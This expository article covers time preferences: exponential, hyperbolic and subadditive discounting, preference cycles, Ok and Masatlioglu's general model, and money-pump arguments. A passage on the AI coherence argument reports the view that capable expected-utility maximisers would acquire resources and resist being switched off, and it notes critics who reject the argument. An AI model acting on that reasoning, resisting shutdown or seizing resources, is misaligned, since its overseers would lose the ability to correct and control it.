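# Intransitive and non-exponential time preferences, and whether they escape money-pump and coherence arguments

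## Dated rewards, preference cycles and the argument from coherence

Time preference is how an agent ranks rewards that arrive at different dates, such as $100 now and $110 next week. Economists have mostly modelled it with exponential discounting, under which a reward loses the same proportion of its value for every period of waiting. People often choose differently. Many dislike a week's delay that starts today but hardly mind one that starts in a year, so they make plans that they later drop. Some rank dated rewards in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Critics argue that a trader who understood either group's preferences could take money from them and give nothing in return. Some writers on artificial intelligence use this kind of argument to predict that capable AI systems will avoid such losses, and will therefore have the orderly preferences that decision theory recommends.

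### Dated rewards and how an agent ranks them

A dated reward is a pair (x, t), where x is a prize and t is the time at which the agent receives it, such as ($100, today) or ($250, two weeks from today). Ok and Masatlioglu (2003) use such pairs throughout *A General Theory of Time Preferences* and acknowledge that their results do not cover streams of consumption, such as a salary or a pension. Dated rewards suit problems that involve a single event, such as cutting down a tree or closing a deal.

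A preference relation specifies, for any two options A and B, whether an agent considers A at least as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses this relation to define strict preference and indifference. An agent strictly prefers A to B if it considers A at least as good as B but does not consider B at least as good as A. It is indifferent between them if it considers each at least as good as the other.

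*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, such as $100 today and $110 next week, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is easy to confuse with having no verdict at all. Suppose someone cannot choose between $5,000 next year and $20,000 in fifteen years. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to either option would make them prefer it. If the extra dollar makes no difference, they have what Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

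*Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. For example, an agent that finds $100 today at least as good as $105 next week, and $105 next week at least as good as $109 in two weeks, must find $100 today at least as good as $109 in two weeks.

*Quasitransitivity* is a weaker condition, which requires only strict preference to be transitive. Ok and Masatlioglu describe a bargainer who treats the delay between one offer and the next as negligible. This person is indifferent between $10 today and $10 tomorrow, and between $10 tomorrow and $10 the day after. Long delays do matter to them, though. Suppose two days is long enough that they strictly prefer $10 today to $10 the day after tomorrow. Their indifference is then not transitive, but their strict preference still is, because these three options contain no chain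 of strict preferences that could violate transitivity.

A *preference cycle* is a more serious failure. Ok and Masatlioglu give this one, where ≻ stands for strict preference:

($100, today) ≻ ($250, in two weeks) ≻ ($200, next week) ≻ ($100, today).

A person might wait from today until next week for an extra $100, and one more week for a further $50, yet refuse to wait the full two weeks for the extra $150. Ok and Masatlioglu don't find these preferences very strange, and it is not hard to imagine having them. They become a problem when all three rewards are available at once, because whichever one the person picks, they strictly prefer another.

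### What a utility function requires

A utility function represents an agent's preferences if it gives every option a number, and gives A at least as high a number as B exactly when the agent considers A at least as good as B. Only the order of the numbers matters here. The ordering of real numbers is complete and transitive, so preferences that lack either property cannot be represented this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both properties as necessary conditions.

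No utility function can represent this cycle. It would have to give $100 today a higher number than $250 in two weeks, $250 in two weeks a higher number than $200 next week, and $200 next week a higher number than $100 today, so the number for $100 today would have to be higher than itself. The same problem arises under a weaker requirement, that the function give a higher number to whatever the agent strictly prefers, with no constraint on other pairs. Such a function can represent an agent with preferential gaps, but it can't represent the cycle, because every preference in the cycle is strict.

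The bargainer with the $10 offers has no utility function in the full sense either. The two indifferences would require all three offers to have the same utility, but the strict preference would require two of them to differ. We can still represent this agent's preferences completely if we give the offers values of 10, 9.7 and 9.4 and say that the agent strictly prefers one offer to another only when its value is more than 0.5 higher. No threshold can represent the cycle, because the values would still have to fall at every step and end where they began.

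Completeness and transitivity are also sufficient for a utility function when the list of options is finite, but not when prizes can be any real amount. For example, suppose an agent always chooses the larger prize and uses the date only to break ties. Its preferences are complete and transitive, but no assignment of real numbers to the options can match its ranking. Economists close this technical gap by assuming that preferences are continuous.

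### Two ways to discount

The usual utility functions over dated rewards multiply the prize's utility at the moment of receipt by a discount function D(t), which depends only on how far ahead the reward lies. For simplicity, a prize's utility here is its amount in dollars.

Exponential discounting applies the same factor δ for every period of delay, so D(t) = δ^t. With δ = 0.5 per week, $110 in one week is worth 0.5 × $110 = $55 now, and $110 in two weeks is worth 0.25 × $110 = $27.50. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the model in 1937. Callender recounts in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that Samuelson thought many of its assumptions arbitrary and disavowed any connection with what is good for people. The model became a standard of rationality only later, largely through a 1955 article by Robert Strotz, which economists took to prove that only exponential discounters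 stick to their plans.

In hyperbolic discounting, the discount rate falls with delay, as in the discount function D(t) = 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.5 per week, $120 in one week is worth $120/1.5 = $80 now. A reward loses a third of its value over the first week of delay, a quarter of what remains over the second, and a fifth of what then remains over the third.

Experimenters have repeatedly found that many people choose $100 now over $120 in a week, but $120 in a year and a week over $100 in a year. The hyperbolic discounter just described does the same. It values the near rewards at $100 and $80, and the distant ones, 52 and 53 weeks away, at $100/27, or about $3.70, and $120/27.5, or about $4.36. No exponential discounter can choose this way, because delaying both rewards by a year multiplies their values by the same number and so preserves their ranking. This property is called *stationarity*,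 which means that, at one evaluation time, the ranking of two dated rewards stays the same when both are shifted by the same delay.

### A cycle is not a reversal

The pattern with $100 and $120 is often called "preference reversal", including by Ok and Masatlioglu. The name is misleading because the person states both preferences on the same day, about two different pairs of rewards, and hasn't changed their mind. As Callender writes, "No time, no reversal." In a genuine reversal, an agent ranks the same two dated rewards one way now and the other way later, which is a failure of *time consistency*.

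The table below shows a hyperbolic discounter's preference reversals. It lists the values that a discounter with k = 0.5 per week assigns, on two different days, to the three rewards of the cycle above, with their dates fixed as 1, 8 and 15 June.

| Day of evaluation | $100 on 1 June | $200 on 8 June | $250 on 15 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 33.3 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| 1 June | 100 | 133.3 | 125 |

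In May the agent wants the $250 most, but by June it wants the $200 most. Its ranking on each day is complete and transitive, and that day's row of numbers is a valid utility function, but no single utility function represents its rankings on both days.

Nobody could fill in even the June row for the agent with the cycle, because the agent has no utility function on that day. The fault is present at a single moment, whether or not the agent later changes its mind. The agent might hold the same three preferences about the same three dates from May until the money arrives, and so be time consistent. An agent can also be both cyclic and time inconsistent, since a person whose preferences form a cycle today may have a different cycle next month.

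To get from hyperbolic discounting to reversals, the table assumes that the agent measures delay from the current day. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, calls this assumption *time invariance*, which means that preferences depend on how far off a reward is and not on the calendar date of evaluation. Halevy gives the agent a separate complete and transitive ranking for each date of evaluation, and proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. For example, suppose that time invariance and stationarity hold. By time invariance, the evaluation date and both rewards can move forward together without changing the ranking. By stationarity, the rewards alone can then move back to their old dates, again without changing the ranking. The agent therefore ranks the original pair of rewards the same way on the later day, as time consistency requires.

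An agent without stationarity must therefore lack time consistency or time invariance, but it need not lack both. A hyperbolic discounter that measured every delay from 1 January, whatever today's date, would never reverse a preference. Real people can also have stationary preferences without being time consistent, or the reverse. Halevy asked first-year economics students to choose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later. They chose once for payments starting that day and once for payments starting in four weeks, and after the four weeks they were asked again. More than half were time consistent, and a quarter of those had preferences that were not stationary. Of the students who did reverse, about half had stationary preferences. The classic experiment, which asks all its questions on one day, is therefore poor evidence on its own that anyone will abandon a plan.

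### The argument from coherence

The argument against cyclic preferences goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Its usual form is the *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent paying for what it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's example is a newly appointed professor in 1955. The professor prefers an assistant post at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000 because the pay is much better. The professor also prefers an associate post at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because in both cases the higher rank brings more prestige for slightly less money. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the professor holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. A professor who foresaw the whole scheme could turn down one of the trades, but Gustafsson also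 constructs pumps meant to work on people with foresight.

The professor has followed a *dominated strategy*, one that is worse by the agent's own preferences than another available strategy. The professor would have done better to keep the first contract and the $60. Preference reversals have drawn a similar complaint, because an agent that pays in May to exchange the $200 for the $250 may pay again in June to change back.

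The argument about AI also uses the concept of an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that has a utility function over final outcomes and ranks uncertain prospects by the probability-weighted average utility of their outcomes. This is a stronger condition than having a utility function over rewards that are certain. Besides completeness and transitivity, the standard axioms include independence and continuity, which govern how preferences respond to probabilities. An agent with a preference cycle violates transitivity, so it can't have a utility function even over rewards that are certain.

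The coherence argument then runs as follows.

1. An agent that nobody can represent as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will avoid dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will act as expected-utility maximisers.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument from coherence to two writers on AI, Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky opens *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) by asking why an artificial intelligence should care about a formalism that is popular with academics. The proposed answer is that the alternative is wasteful. According to one formulation quoted in Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*, a system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser or "throws away resources in a pareto-suboptimal manner", meaning that it gives up something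 it values and gains nothing in return. Both Bales and Thornley reject the argument, on different grounds.

Most people who advance the argument from coherence also conclude that a capable system that maximises expected utility will look goal-directed, steering towards the outcomes it ranks highest across many situations. They reason that money and computing power would help with a wide range of goals, and being switched off would not, so the system would tend to acquire these resources and resist being switched off. But to steer towards an outcome for months, an agent has to keep wanting it, and having a utility function at each moment doesn't guarantee that. The hyperbolic discounter in the table has preferences that fit a utility function on every single day, yet it stopped wanting the $250 most before the end of June.

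Preference cycles and hyperbolic discounting thus bear on different steps of the coherence argument, and a trade that ruins an agent with one may not affect an agent with the other. The question for each kind of time preference is whether anyone can exploit it, and whether the exploiter has to know something the agent doesn't or could publish every offer in advance and still get paid. If an agent can protect itself, it also has to give something up to do so, perhaps the freedom to revise a plan or some of the preferences it was trying to protect.

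## A general model of choice between dated rewards

A hyperbolic discounter can value each reward separately and pick the one with the highest value. An agent whose preferences form a cycle cannot do this, because no set of values fits its choices. A formula that covers both agents therefore has to compare rewards in pairs. Ok and Masatlioglu found one that needs only a utility for each prize and a number for each pair of dates. We can also use it to calculate how much a trader could take from an agent with cyclic preferences.

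### How the formula compares two rewards

In this model, an agent strictly prefers (x, t) to (y, s) exactly when

U(x) > U(y) + φ(s, t),

and is indifferent when the two sides are equal. U gives each prize a utility regardless of its date. The delay term φ(s, t) is what the difference in dates adds to the case for y, or takes away from it. If y arrives first, φ(s, t) is positive or zero, and x has to be better than y by more than this amount to win. If y arrives second, φ(s, t) is negative or zero. When both rewards arrive on the same date, it is zero.

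The two delay terms for any pair of dates are equal and opposite, so φ(s, t) + φ(t, s) = 0. Without this condition, the preference between two rewards could depend on which one we write on the left.

Suppose U is the natural logarithm of the amount in dollars, and the delay term φ(0, 1) for today and next week is 0.2. The agent prefers a payment next week to $100 today only if the payment's logarithm is more than 0.2 higher, which means it must exceed $100 × e^0.2, or about $122. The agent therefore turns down $110 next week and accepts $130. In effect, it charges 22% interest for the week. Each pair of dates can have its own interest rate, and the rate for two weeks need not match the two one-week rates compounded.

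The agent holds all these preferences at a single evaluation time. Anreiter (2010), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, follows Ok and Masatlioglu in calling them commitment preferences, meaning that the agent prefers (x, t) to (y, s) if it would choose (x, t) when it can commit today to either one. The formula doesn't determine what the agent will prefer next week. Ok and Masatlioglu add an assumption about later preferences, time invariance, only when they ask whether such an agent can make a plan it will carry out.

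### What the axioms require

Ok and Masatlioglu prove that an agent's preferences fit the formula if and only if they meet some background conditions and six axioms. The background conditions are that the agent can compare any two dated rewards, has continuous preferences, and ranks prizes received on the same date transitively, without ties, and in the same order on every date. The last condition excludes Anreiter's example of someone whose taste for champagne increases on New Year's Eve.

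Axiom A1 requires that a change in the prize can offset any difference in dates. For any reward and any other date, some prize on that date is large enough to be at least as good as the reward, and some prize is small enough to be no better than the reward. An agent that prefers one cent today to any sum tomorrow violates A1.

Axiom A2 requires that if an agent prefers a reward to some alternative, it must still do so after we improve the reward's prize, bring its date forward, or both. For example, an agent that prefers $100 in two weeks to $80 today must also prefer $120 in two weeks to $80 today, and $100 in one week to $80 today.

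A2 is hard to dispute for money, which the agent can keep if it arrives early, but it is less secure for pleasures. Anreiter describes an experiment in which the behavioural economists George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people when they would like a dinner at a fancy French restaurant, and 89% preferred the third of five weekends to the first. For unpleasant prizes, such as a visit to the dentist, Ok and Masatlioglu reverse the part of the axiom that concerns time, so that later is better.

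Axiom A3 requires transitivity whenever at least two of the three rewards arrive on the same date. It rules out this cycle:

($100, today) ≻ ($130, next week) ≻ ($120, next week) ≻ ($100, today).

An agent with these preferences will wait a week for $120 but not for $130. The wait is the same length in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Ok and Masatlioglu regard such a cycle as irrational. But they allow cycles that involve three different dates, like the one with $100, $250 and $200, because a person might not feel a delay until it has lasted two periods.

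Distinguishing cycles over two dates from cycles over three is sensible in a theory of how people react to delay, but it doesn't separate exploitable preferences from safe ones. A trader can lead an agent around either kind of cycle equally well.

The other three axioms, B1 to B3, keep prizes and dates separate, so that a given wait has the same effect on every prize. They are easiest to understand as rules about how a prize on one date converts into an equally good prize on another. For each prize next week, for example, there is exactly one prize today that the agent finds equally good. For an exponential discounter with δ = 0.5 per week, whose utility is the amount in dollars, this conversion halves every prize.

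Axiom B1 requires that the order of two successive conversions make no difference. Conversions that each multiply the prize by a fixed factor satisfy this. But suppose one wait costs a flat $5 and another halves the prize. Then $100 becomes $47.50 if we subtract the $5 first and $45 if we subtract it last, which violates B1. Ok and Masatlioglu concede that B1 can be disputed, but point out that it is easy to test.

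Axiom B2 requires that any series of conversions that returns one prize to its original amount does the same for every prize. B3 is a purely technical condition that excludes agents whose conversions, starting from a single prize, generate a set of amounts as irregular as the Cantor set, which has no isolated points but contains no interval. Ok and Masatlioglu's only argument for B3 is that all the standard models satisfy it.

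The proof shows that, under these axioms, we can measure prizes on a scale U where every conversion adds or subtracts a constant. These constants are the delay terms. If U is the natural logarithm, for example, halving a prize lowers U by 0.693.

*A Theory of (Relative) Discounting* (Ok and Masatlioglu, 2007) presents a revised version of the theory. In Anreiter's restatement, time is continuous and the formula is multiplicative, while the earlier one was additive. The agent considers (x, t) at least as good as (y, s) when u(x) ≥ η(s, t)u(y). Taking logarithms gives the formula above, with U = ln u and φ = ln η.

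The published axioms differ more. A1 and A2 appear almost unchanged as "outcome sensitivity" and "monotonicity". "Path independence" is B1 restricted to the case where two of its four dates coincide. "Separability" requires that if two pairs of prizes both balance the wait between two dates, and one pair also balances the wait between two other dates, then the other pair does too. A3 is no longer a separate axiom, but the published axioms still allow cycles only across three or more dates.

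The most important addition is "time sensitivity", which requires that any prize, however large, becomes no better than a given reward if we delay it long enough. Delay terms must therefore grow without limit as the delay increases, which the 2003 version did not require.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting as special cases

An agent with a discount function D and a utility function u prefers (x, t) to (y, s) when D(t)u(x) > D(s)u(y). Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

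ln u(x) > ln u(y) + ln(D(s)/D(t)).

This is Ok and Masatlioglu's formula with U = ln u and the delay term φ(s, t) = ln(D(s)/D(t)). We can now write the delay term for each of the familiar models.

- For exponential discounting, where D(t) = δ^t, φ(s, t) = (s − t) ln δ. Since ln δ is negative, the term is positive when s comes before t. Every period of waiting costs the same amount, −ln δ.
- For hyperbolic discounting with D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), φ(s, t) = ln((1 + kt)/(1 + ks)). A week's wait costs less the later it starts.
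- Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler model that economists often use in place of the hyperbolic one. It multiplies the value of every reward that isn't immediate by a factor β below 1 and otherwise discounts exponentially, so D(0) = 1 and D(t) = βδ^t for later dates. If both dates are in the future, β cancels and φ(s, t) = (s − t) ln δ, as in exponential discounting. If s is today and t is later, φ(0, t) = −(t ln δ + ln β).

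Anreiter cites one set of estimates, with β about 0.7 and δ about 0.957 per year. With these values, the first year of delay lowers the natural logarithm of a reward's discounted value by 0.40, and each later year lowers it by 0.04, so almost all the impatience concerns whether the reward comes now or later.

The preferences in the model are transitive if and only if

φ(r, t) = φ(r, s) + φ(s, t) for any three dates r, s and t.

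In other words, the delay term for a whole wait must equal the sum of the delay terms for its parts, wherever we divide it. In terms of interest, the two-week rate must equal the two one-week rates compounded. Every discount function meets this condition, because ln(D(r)/D(s)) and ln(D(s)/D(t)) add up to ln(D(r)/D(t)). Conversely, if the condition is met, we can recover a discount function from the delay terms by setting D(t) = e^(−φ(0, t)). Within this class, then, an agent's preferences are transitive exactly when it has a discount function.

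Ok and Masatlioglu also prove that transitive, stationary preferences in this class must be exponential. Stationarity makes the discount factor for a wait depend only on the wait's length, so every one-week wait has the same factor, e^(−c). Transitivity makes the factor for a long wait the product of the factors for its parts, so the factor for n weeks is e^(−nc). Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein proved essentially the same result in 1982.

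An agent in this class that isn't an exponential discounter must therefore violate stationarity or transitivity. Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounters violate stationarity. The agent in the next example violates only transitivity.

### A cycle from delays too short to notice

Ok and Masatlioglu describe an agent that treats dates one period apart as if they were the same date. Any longer gap costs it exactly 1/2, however long it is. The utility of a prize is its natural logarithm. This agent has the cycle

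(e^0.6, 2) ≻ (e^0.5, 1) ≻ (e^0.4, 0) ≻ (e^0.6, 2).

If we count the prizes in thousands of dollars and the periods in weeks, the three rewards are $1,822 in two weeks, $1,649 next week and $1,492 today, and the prizes have values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The agent prefers $1,822 in two weeks to $1,649 next week, and $1,649 next week to $1,492 today, because the later prize has the higher value and a one-week difference in delay carries no penalty. A two-week difference carries a penalty of 0.5, which reduces the value of the $1,822 to 0.1. The agent therefore prefers $1,492 today to $1,822 in two weeks.

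Each preference is strict, so the agent's preferences are not even quasitransitive. But they are stationary, because only the length of the gap between rewards matters, not when it begins. An experimenter who tested only whether the agent became more patient about distant rewards would find nothing unusual.

In this model, the bargainer who ignores a one-day delay but not a two-day delay doesn't have a strict cycle among the three $10 offers alone. But suppose the later offers rise to $10.01 tomorrow and $10.02 the day after. The bargainer should then prefer tomorrow's offer to $10 today, and the day after's offer to tomorrow's. If two cents isn't enough to make up for a two-day wait, the bargainer also prefers $10 today to $10.02 the day after tomorrow, which completes a strict cycle.

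To avoid this, the bargainer would have to ignore small differences in money as well as short delays. The model doesn't allow that, because an agent must strictly prefer the larger of two payments on the same date, even if the difference is only a cent.

### How much a circuit of trades can take

What holds for the bargainer holds for every intransitive agent in this class: with suitable prizes, its preferences always contain a strict cycle. The following derivation uses only Ok and Masatlioglu's formula. Suppose that prizes a, b and c arrive at dates r, s and t, and that the agent prefers the first reward to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Then

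U(a) > U(b) + φ(s, r)

U(b) > U(c) + φ(t, s)

U(c) > U(a) + φ(r, t).

When we add the three inequalities, each utility appears once on both sides and cancels. What remains is that the three delay terms add up to less than zero. Swapping the two dates in each term reverses its sign, so we can write the same condition as

S = φ(r, s) + φ(s, t) + φ(t, r) > 0.

A cycle around these dates therefore requires S to be positive, whatever the prizes are. For example, if utility is logarithmic, an agent who chooses $100 today over $250 in two weeks must have φ(0, 2) greater than ln 2.5. If the agent also chooses $200 next week over $100 today, φ(0, 1) is less than ln 2, and if it chooses $250 in two weeks over $200 next week, φ(1, 2) is less than ln 1.25. Since ln 2 + ln 1.25 = ln 2.5, φ(0, 2) must be greater than φ(0, 1) + φ(1, 2). The three choices therefore show that S is positive but not how large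 it is.

The derivation also works in reverse. If transitivity fails, S differs from zero for some three dates. If S is negative, reversing the order of the dates makes it positive. For any prize a, we can choose b so that U(b) = U(a) + φ(r, s) − S/3, and c so that U(c) = U(b) + φ(s, t) − S/3, because U takes every real value. All three preferences then hold by a margin of S/3, so the agent has a strict cycle.

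For three successive dates, taken from last to first, S is the penalty for the whole wait minus the sum of the penalties for its two parts. The table gives these penalties for five agents. The periods are weeks, except for the quasi-hyperbolic discounter, whose parameters are the annual estimates above. The last agent's penalty is a quarter of the square of the gap between two dates, which is from a family of delay terms that Ok and Masatlioglu suggest.

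| Agent | Wait from 0 to 1 | Wait from 1 to 2 | Wait from 0 to 2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.288 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.957 | 0.401 | 0.044 | 0.445 | 0 |
| Ignores gaps of one period | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quarter of the squared gap | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

S also limits how much a trader can take. Suppose the agent that ignores one-week gaps holds $1,822 due in two weeks. It would rather have any amount above $1,105 today, because the two-week wait counts 0.5 against the later reward. A trader offers $1,110 today, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers $1,115 next week for the $1,110 today, and then $1,120 in two weeks for the $1,115. The agent accepts both times, because it gets more money and ignores the extra week. After three trades, each of which it strictly preferred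 to make, it holds $1,120 due in two weeks instead of $1,822 due on the same day, a loss of 38.5%.

Adding up the inequalities for the three trades shows that the utility of the final prize must be more than the utility of the original prize minus S. The trader can get closer to this limit by choosing smaller increments, but can't reach it. If utility is logarithmic, the agent keeps more than e^(−S) of the prize. With S = 0.5, the agent can lose up to 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, of its prize in one circuit, and up to 39% of what is left in the next. After five circuits it might have little more than 8% of its original prize.

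S on its own is not a good way to compare agents, because its size depends on the scale of U. If we double U and all the delay terms, S doubles but the agent makes the same choices. The loss in money doesn't change, so it is a better measure. Exponential discounting has a similar ambiguity. An agent with u(x) = x and δ = 0.5 ranks all dated rewards the same way as an agent with u(x) = √x and δ of about 0.71, so we can't infer δ from these rankings without first choosing a utility function.

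The agent that ignores one-week gaps violates time sensitivity, one of the published axioms. Its penalty for delay never exceeds 0.5, so it prefers $2,000 in a thousand years to $1,000 today. But adding time sensitivity doesn't remove the cycles. The agent whose penalty is a quarter of the squared gap satisfies all the published axioms, and a trader can take just as much from it as from the first agent in a circuit around today, next week and the week after. The trader can take even more when the dates are two weeks apart. The penalty is then 4 for the full four-week wait and 1 for each half, so S is 2 and one circuit can take up to 86% of the prize.

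Both of these agents discount the full wait from today to week two more than its parts combined. The psychologist Daniel Read found the opposite pattern in his experiments, where people discounted a delay more when it was divided. For people like this, S is positive when we take the dates from first to last, so the trader has to go around the circuit in the opposite direction, but a larger S still means a larger possible loss.

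For every agent with a discount function, S is zero for any three dates. A trader therefore gains nothing by offering a hyperbolic discounter a cycle of exchanges on a single day, however steeply it discounts. To profit from the discounter's preference reversals, the trader has to wait for its preferences to change.

### What the model leaves out

Extending the model from single rewards to streams would be difficult. An agent with a discount function can value a salary by adding up the present values of the payments, but a cyclic agent has no present values to add. Ok and Masatlioglu write that it is not even clear what the natural generalisation of their model would be. People's choices between streams also depend on how the rewards are spread out. When Loewenstein and Prelec added a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend to both schedules, the share of people who wanted the French dinner on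 the third weekend fell from 89% to 51%.

The model doesn't cover risk either. U's scale for prizes comes from trade-offs between prizes and dates, so U doesn't determine whether an agent would gamble $100 for an even chance of $250. Ok and Masatlioglu left the extension to risk open, and the later *A theory of time preferences over risky outcomes* addresses it.

The requirement that a wait affect every prize in the same way is also open to doubt, because people seem to be more patient about larger sums. The economist Richard Thaler found in 1981 that, on average, his subjects were indifferent between $15 now and four times as much ($60) in a year, and between $3,000 now and only a third more ($4,000) in a year.

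Ok and Masatlioglu reply that even an exponential discounter could make these choices, for example one with δ = 0.95 and the utility function u(x) = x^0.42 + 45.9. The example fits Thaler's numbers well, but it gives a prize of almost nothing a utility of about 45.9. An agent with these preferences would take one cent today over $8 in a year. This violates A1, because no payment today is small enough to be worse than that $8. Other utility functions could fit the same numbers without this flaw, but their logarithm would have to rise as much between $3,000 and $4,000 as between $15 and $60.

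No choice of utility function lets the model represent an agent who discounts the utility of larger prizes at a lower rate. Ok and Masatlioglu accept that such preferences generally violate B1. Noor and Takeoka (2022) cite laboratory and field evidence that people are more patient for larger rewards. In *Constrained Optimal Discounting*, Noor and Takeoka (2026) model an agent with limited cognitive resources whose impatience in one period relative to another changes with the size of the rewards.

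Discounting that depends on the size of the prize doesn't by itself lead to cycles. Jess Benhabib, Alberto Bisin and Andrew Schotter proposed a model in which an agent values a reward at D(t)u(x) − c(t), where c(t) is a fixed cost of thinking t periods ahead. The fixed cost matters more for small prizes than for large ones, so the model violates B1. But the agent still assigns every dated reward a single number, so its preferences are transitive.

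Preferences outside the class can also be intransitive without containing a strict cycle. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti's model is an example, because its agent overlooks small differences even between prizes that arrive on the same date.

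## Subadditive discounting: when dividing a delay raises its cost

Daniel Read's *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (2001) defines subadditive discounting as discounting a reward more over a delay when the delay is divided into parts than when it is left whole. Suppose a person discounts a reward by 20% over any eight-month delay, but by only 28% over any sixteen-month delay. Two eight-month delays in a row would reduce the reward's value by 36%, so this person discounts the reward more when the sixteen months are divided in two.

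Let F(s, t) be the discount factor for the wait from date s to date t. If utility is the amount in dollars, $100 at t is then worth $100 × F(s, t) at s. For any three successive dates r, s and t, the economists al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2014), in *Foundations and Properties of Time Discount Functions*, define discounting as

- subadditive if F(r, s) × F(s, t) < F(r, t),
- additive if F(r, s) × F(s, t) = F(r, t),
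- superadditive if F(r, s) × F(s, t) > F(r, t).

The inequality is easy to get backwards because a lower discount factor means heavier discounting. In their 2003 manuscript, Ok and Masatlioglu describe Read's finding as more discounting over a whole period than over its parts combined, which is superadditivity. Their cycle with $100, $250 and $200 is also superadditive, because the person accepts each one-week wait but refuses the two-week wait.

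Every discount function, whether exponential or hyperbolic, gives additive factors, so none can describe a person whose factors are subadditive. In *Preferences over Time and under Uncertainty* (2021), al-Nowaihi and Dhami suggest that people may discount this way because dividing a wait makes them more aware of time passing, much as counting the seconds makes a minute seem longer.

### From two discount factors to a cycle

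The discount factors in the opening example are 0.8 for any eight-month delay and 0.72 for any sixteen-month delay. They are subadditive because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 is less than 0.72. Suppose the person can have $100 now, $120 in eight months or $145 in sixteen months, and compares any two by discounting the later one to the date of the earlier one.

| Choice | Value of the later reward at the earlier date | Preferred reward |
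|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $120 in 8 months | 0.8 × $120 = $96 | $100 now |
| $120 in 8 months or $145 in 16 months | 0.8 × $145 = $116 | $120 in 8 months |
| $100 now or $145 in 16 months | 0.72 × $145 = $104.40 | $145 in 16 months |

The person prefers $100 now to $120 in eight months, $120 in eight months to $145 in sixteen, and $145 in sixteen months to $100 now. They won't wait either eight-month period for the extra money it brings, but they will wait the full sixteen months for an extra $45. A trader could get this person to exchange the $145 payment for the $120 one, then the $120 for the $100, and then the $100 for the original $145.

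The cycle occurs only for certain amounts. With $100 now and $145 in sixteen months, the middle payment has to be between $116 and $125, or one of the first two preferences changes. If we can choose the middle payment freely, the final payment can be anything between $100/0.72, or about $139, and $100/0.64, or about $156. For an additive discounter these two limits would be equal, so no cycle would be possible.

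Read proposed a formula for such factors, which Scholten and Read (2006), in *Discounting by Intervals*, restate. In slightly different notation, it is

F(s, t) = e^(−k(t − s)^p), with k > 0 and 0 < p < 1.

If p were 1, this would be exponential discounting. Because p is below 1, doubling a wait less than doubles the exponent. With time measured in eight-month periods, the factors 0.8 and 0.72 fit the formula when k is about 0.223 and p is about 0.56. The discount depends only on the length of the wait, not on when it starts, so these preferences are stationary, but they are not transitive. In Ok and Masatlioglu's general model, the delay term φ(s, t) is k(t − s)^p. The agent with a penalty of a quarter of the squared gap has a term of the same form with an exponent of 2, which makes it superadditive.

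In *Intransitive intertemporal choice*, Roelofsma and Read (2000) looked for such cycles in people's choices among four payments: 7 Dutch guilders in one week, 8 in two weeks, 9 in four weeks and 10 in seven weeks. A guilder was then worth about a third of a British pound. In the most common cycle, people chose the earlier payment from each neighbouring pair, so they would not wait one, two or three weeks longer for one more guilder. But they preferred 10 guilders in seven weeks to 7 in one week, which meant waiting six weeks longer for three more guilders.

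A majority of the responses were intransitive, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who tossed a coin for every answer would be intransitive 62.5% of the time. Four payments make six pairs, and 40 of the 64 possible sets of answers contain a cycle. The direction of the cycles is more informative, because coin tosses would not favour subadditive cycles over superadditive ones.

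### How subadditivity can pass for hyperbolic discounting

If an experimenter compared payments today with payments after various delays, the person in the example would reveal a discount factor of 0.8 for eight months and 0.72 for sixteen. A reward loses 28% of its value per year at the first rate and only 22% at the second, so the person seems to discount the distant future at a lower rate, as a hyperbolic discounter does. A hyperbolic function that Loewenstein and Prelec proposed in 1992, D(t) = (1 + αt)^(−β/α), fits both factors if α is about 1.9 and β about 0.4, with t measured in eight-month periods.

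The two explanations predict different choices over the second eight months. A hyperbolic discounter with these factors discounts that period by a factor of 0.72/0.8 = 0.9. To this discounter, $145 at month 16 is worth the same as $130.50 at month 8, so it is preferred to $120 at month 8. The subadditive discounter applies 0.8 again and prefers the $120. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary when a wait begins independently of how long it lasts.

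Scholten and Read describe a simple way to separate the effect of a wait's starting date from the effect of dividing the wait. An experimenter asks someone what amount in three years would be as good as £100 in one year. The experimenter then asks what amount in two years would be as good as £100 in one year, and what amount in three years would be as good as that. If the person wants a different rate of compensation for the second one-year wait than for the first, the starting date matters. If the final amount differs from the answer to the first question, dividing the wait matters.

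Read ran three choice experiments to test whether subadditivity could account for declining impatience, the apparent fall in the discount rate over longer delays. All three produced strong evidence of subadditive discounting and no evidence of declining impatience. How much people discounted over a wait depended on its length, but not on how soon it began. Read concluded by questioning whether hyperbolic discounting is a plausible account of time preference.

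Read and Roelofsma's *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting* (2003) then tested whether the result depended on asking people to choose. Participants instead stated the amount that would make two options equally good, a method called matching. The study again found strong evidence of subadditivity, but also weak evidence of increasing patience. Read and Roelofsma suggested that subadditivity alone might still explain all their results.

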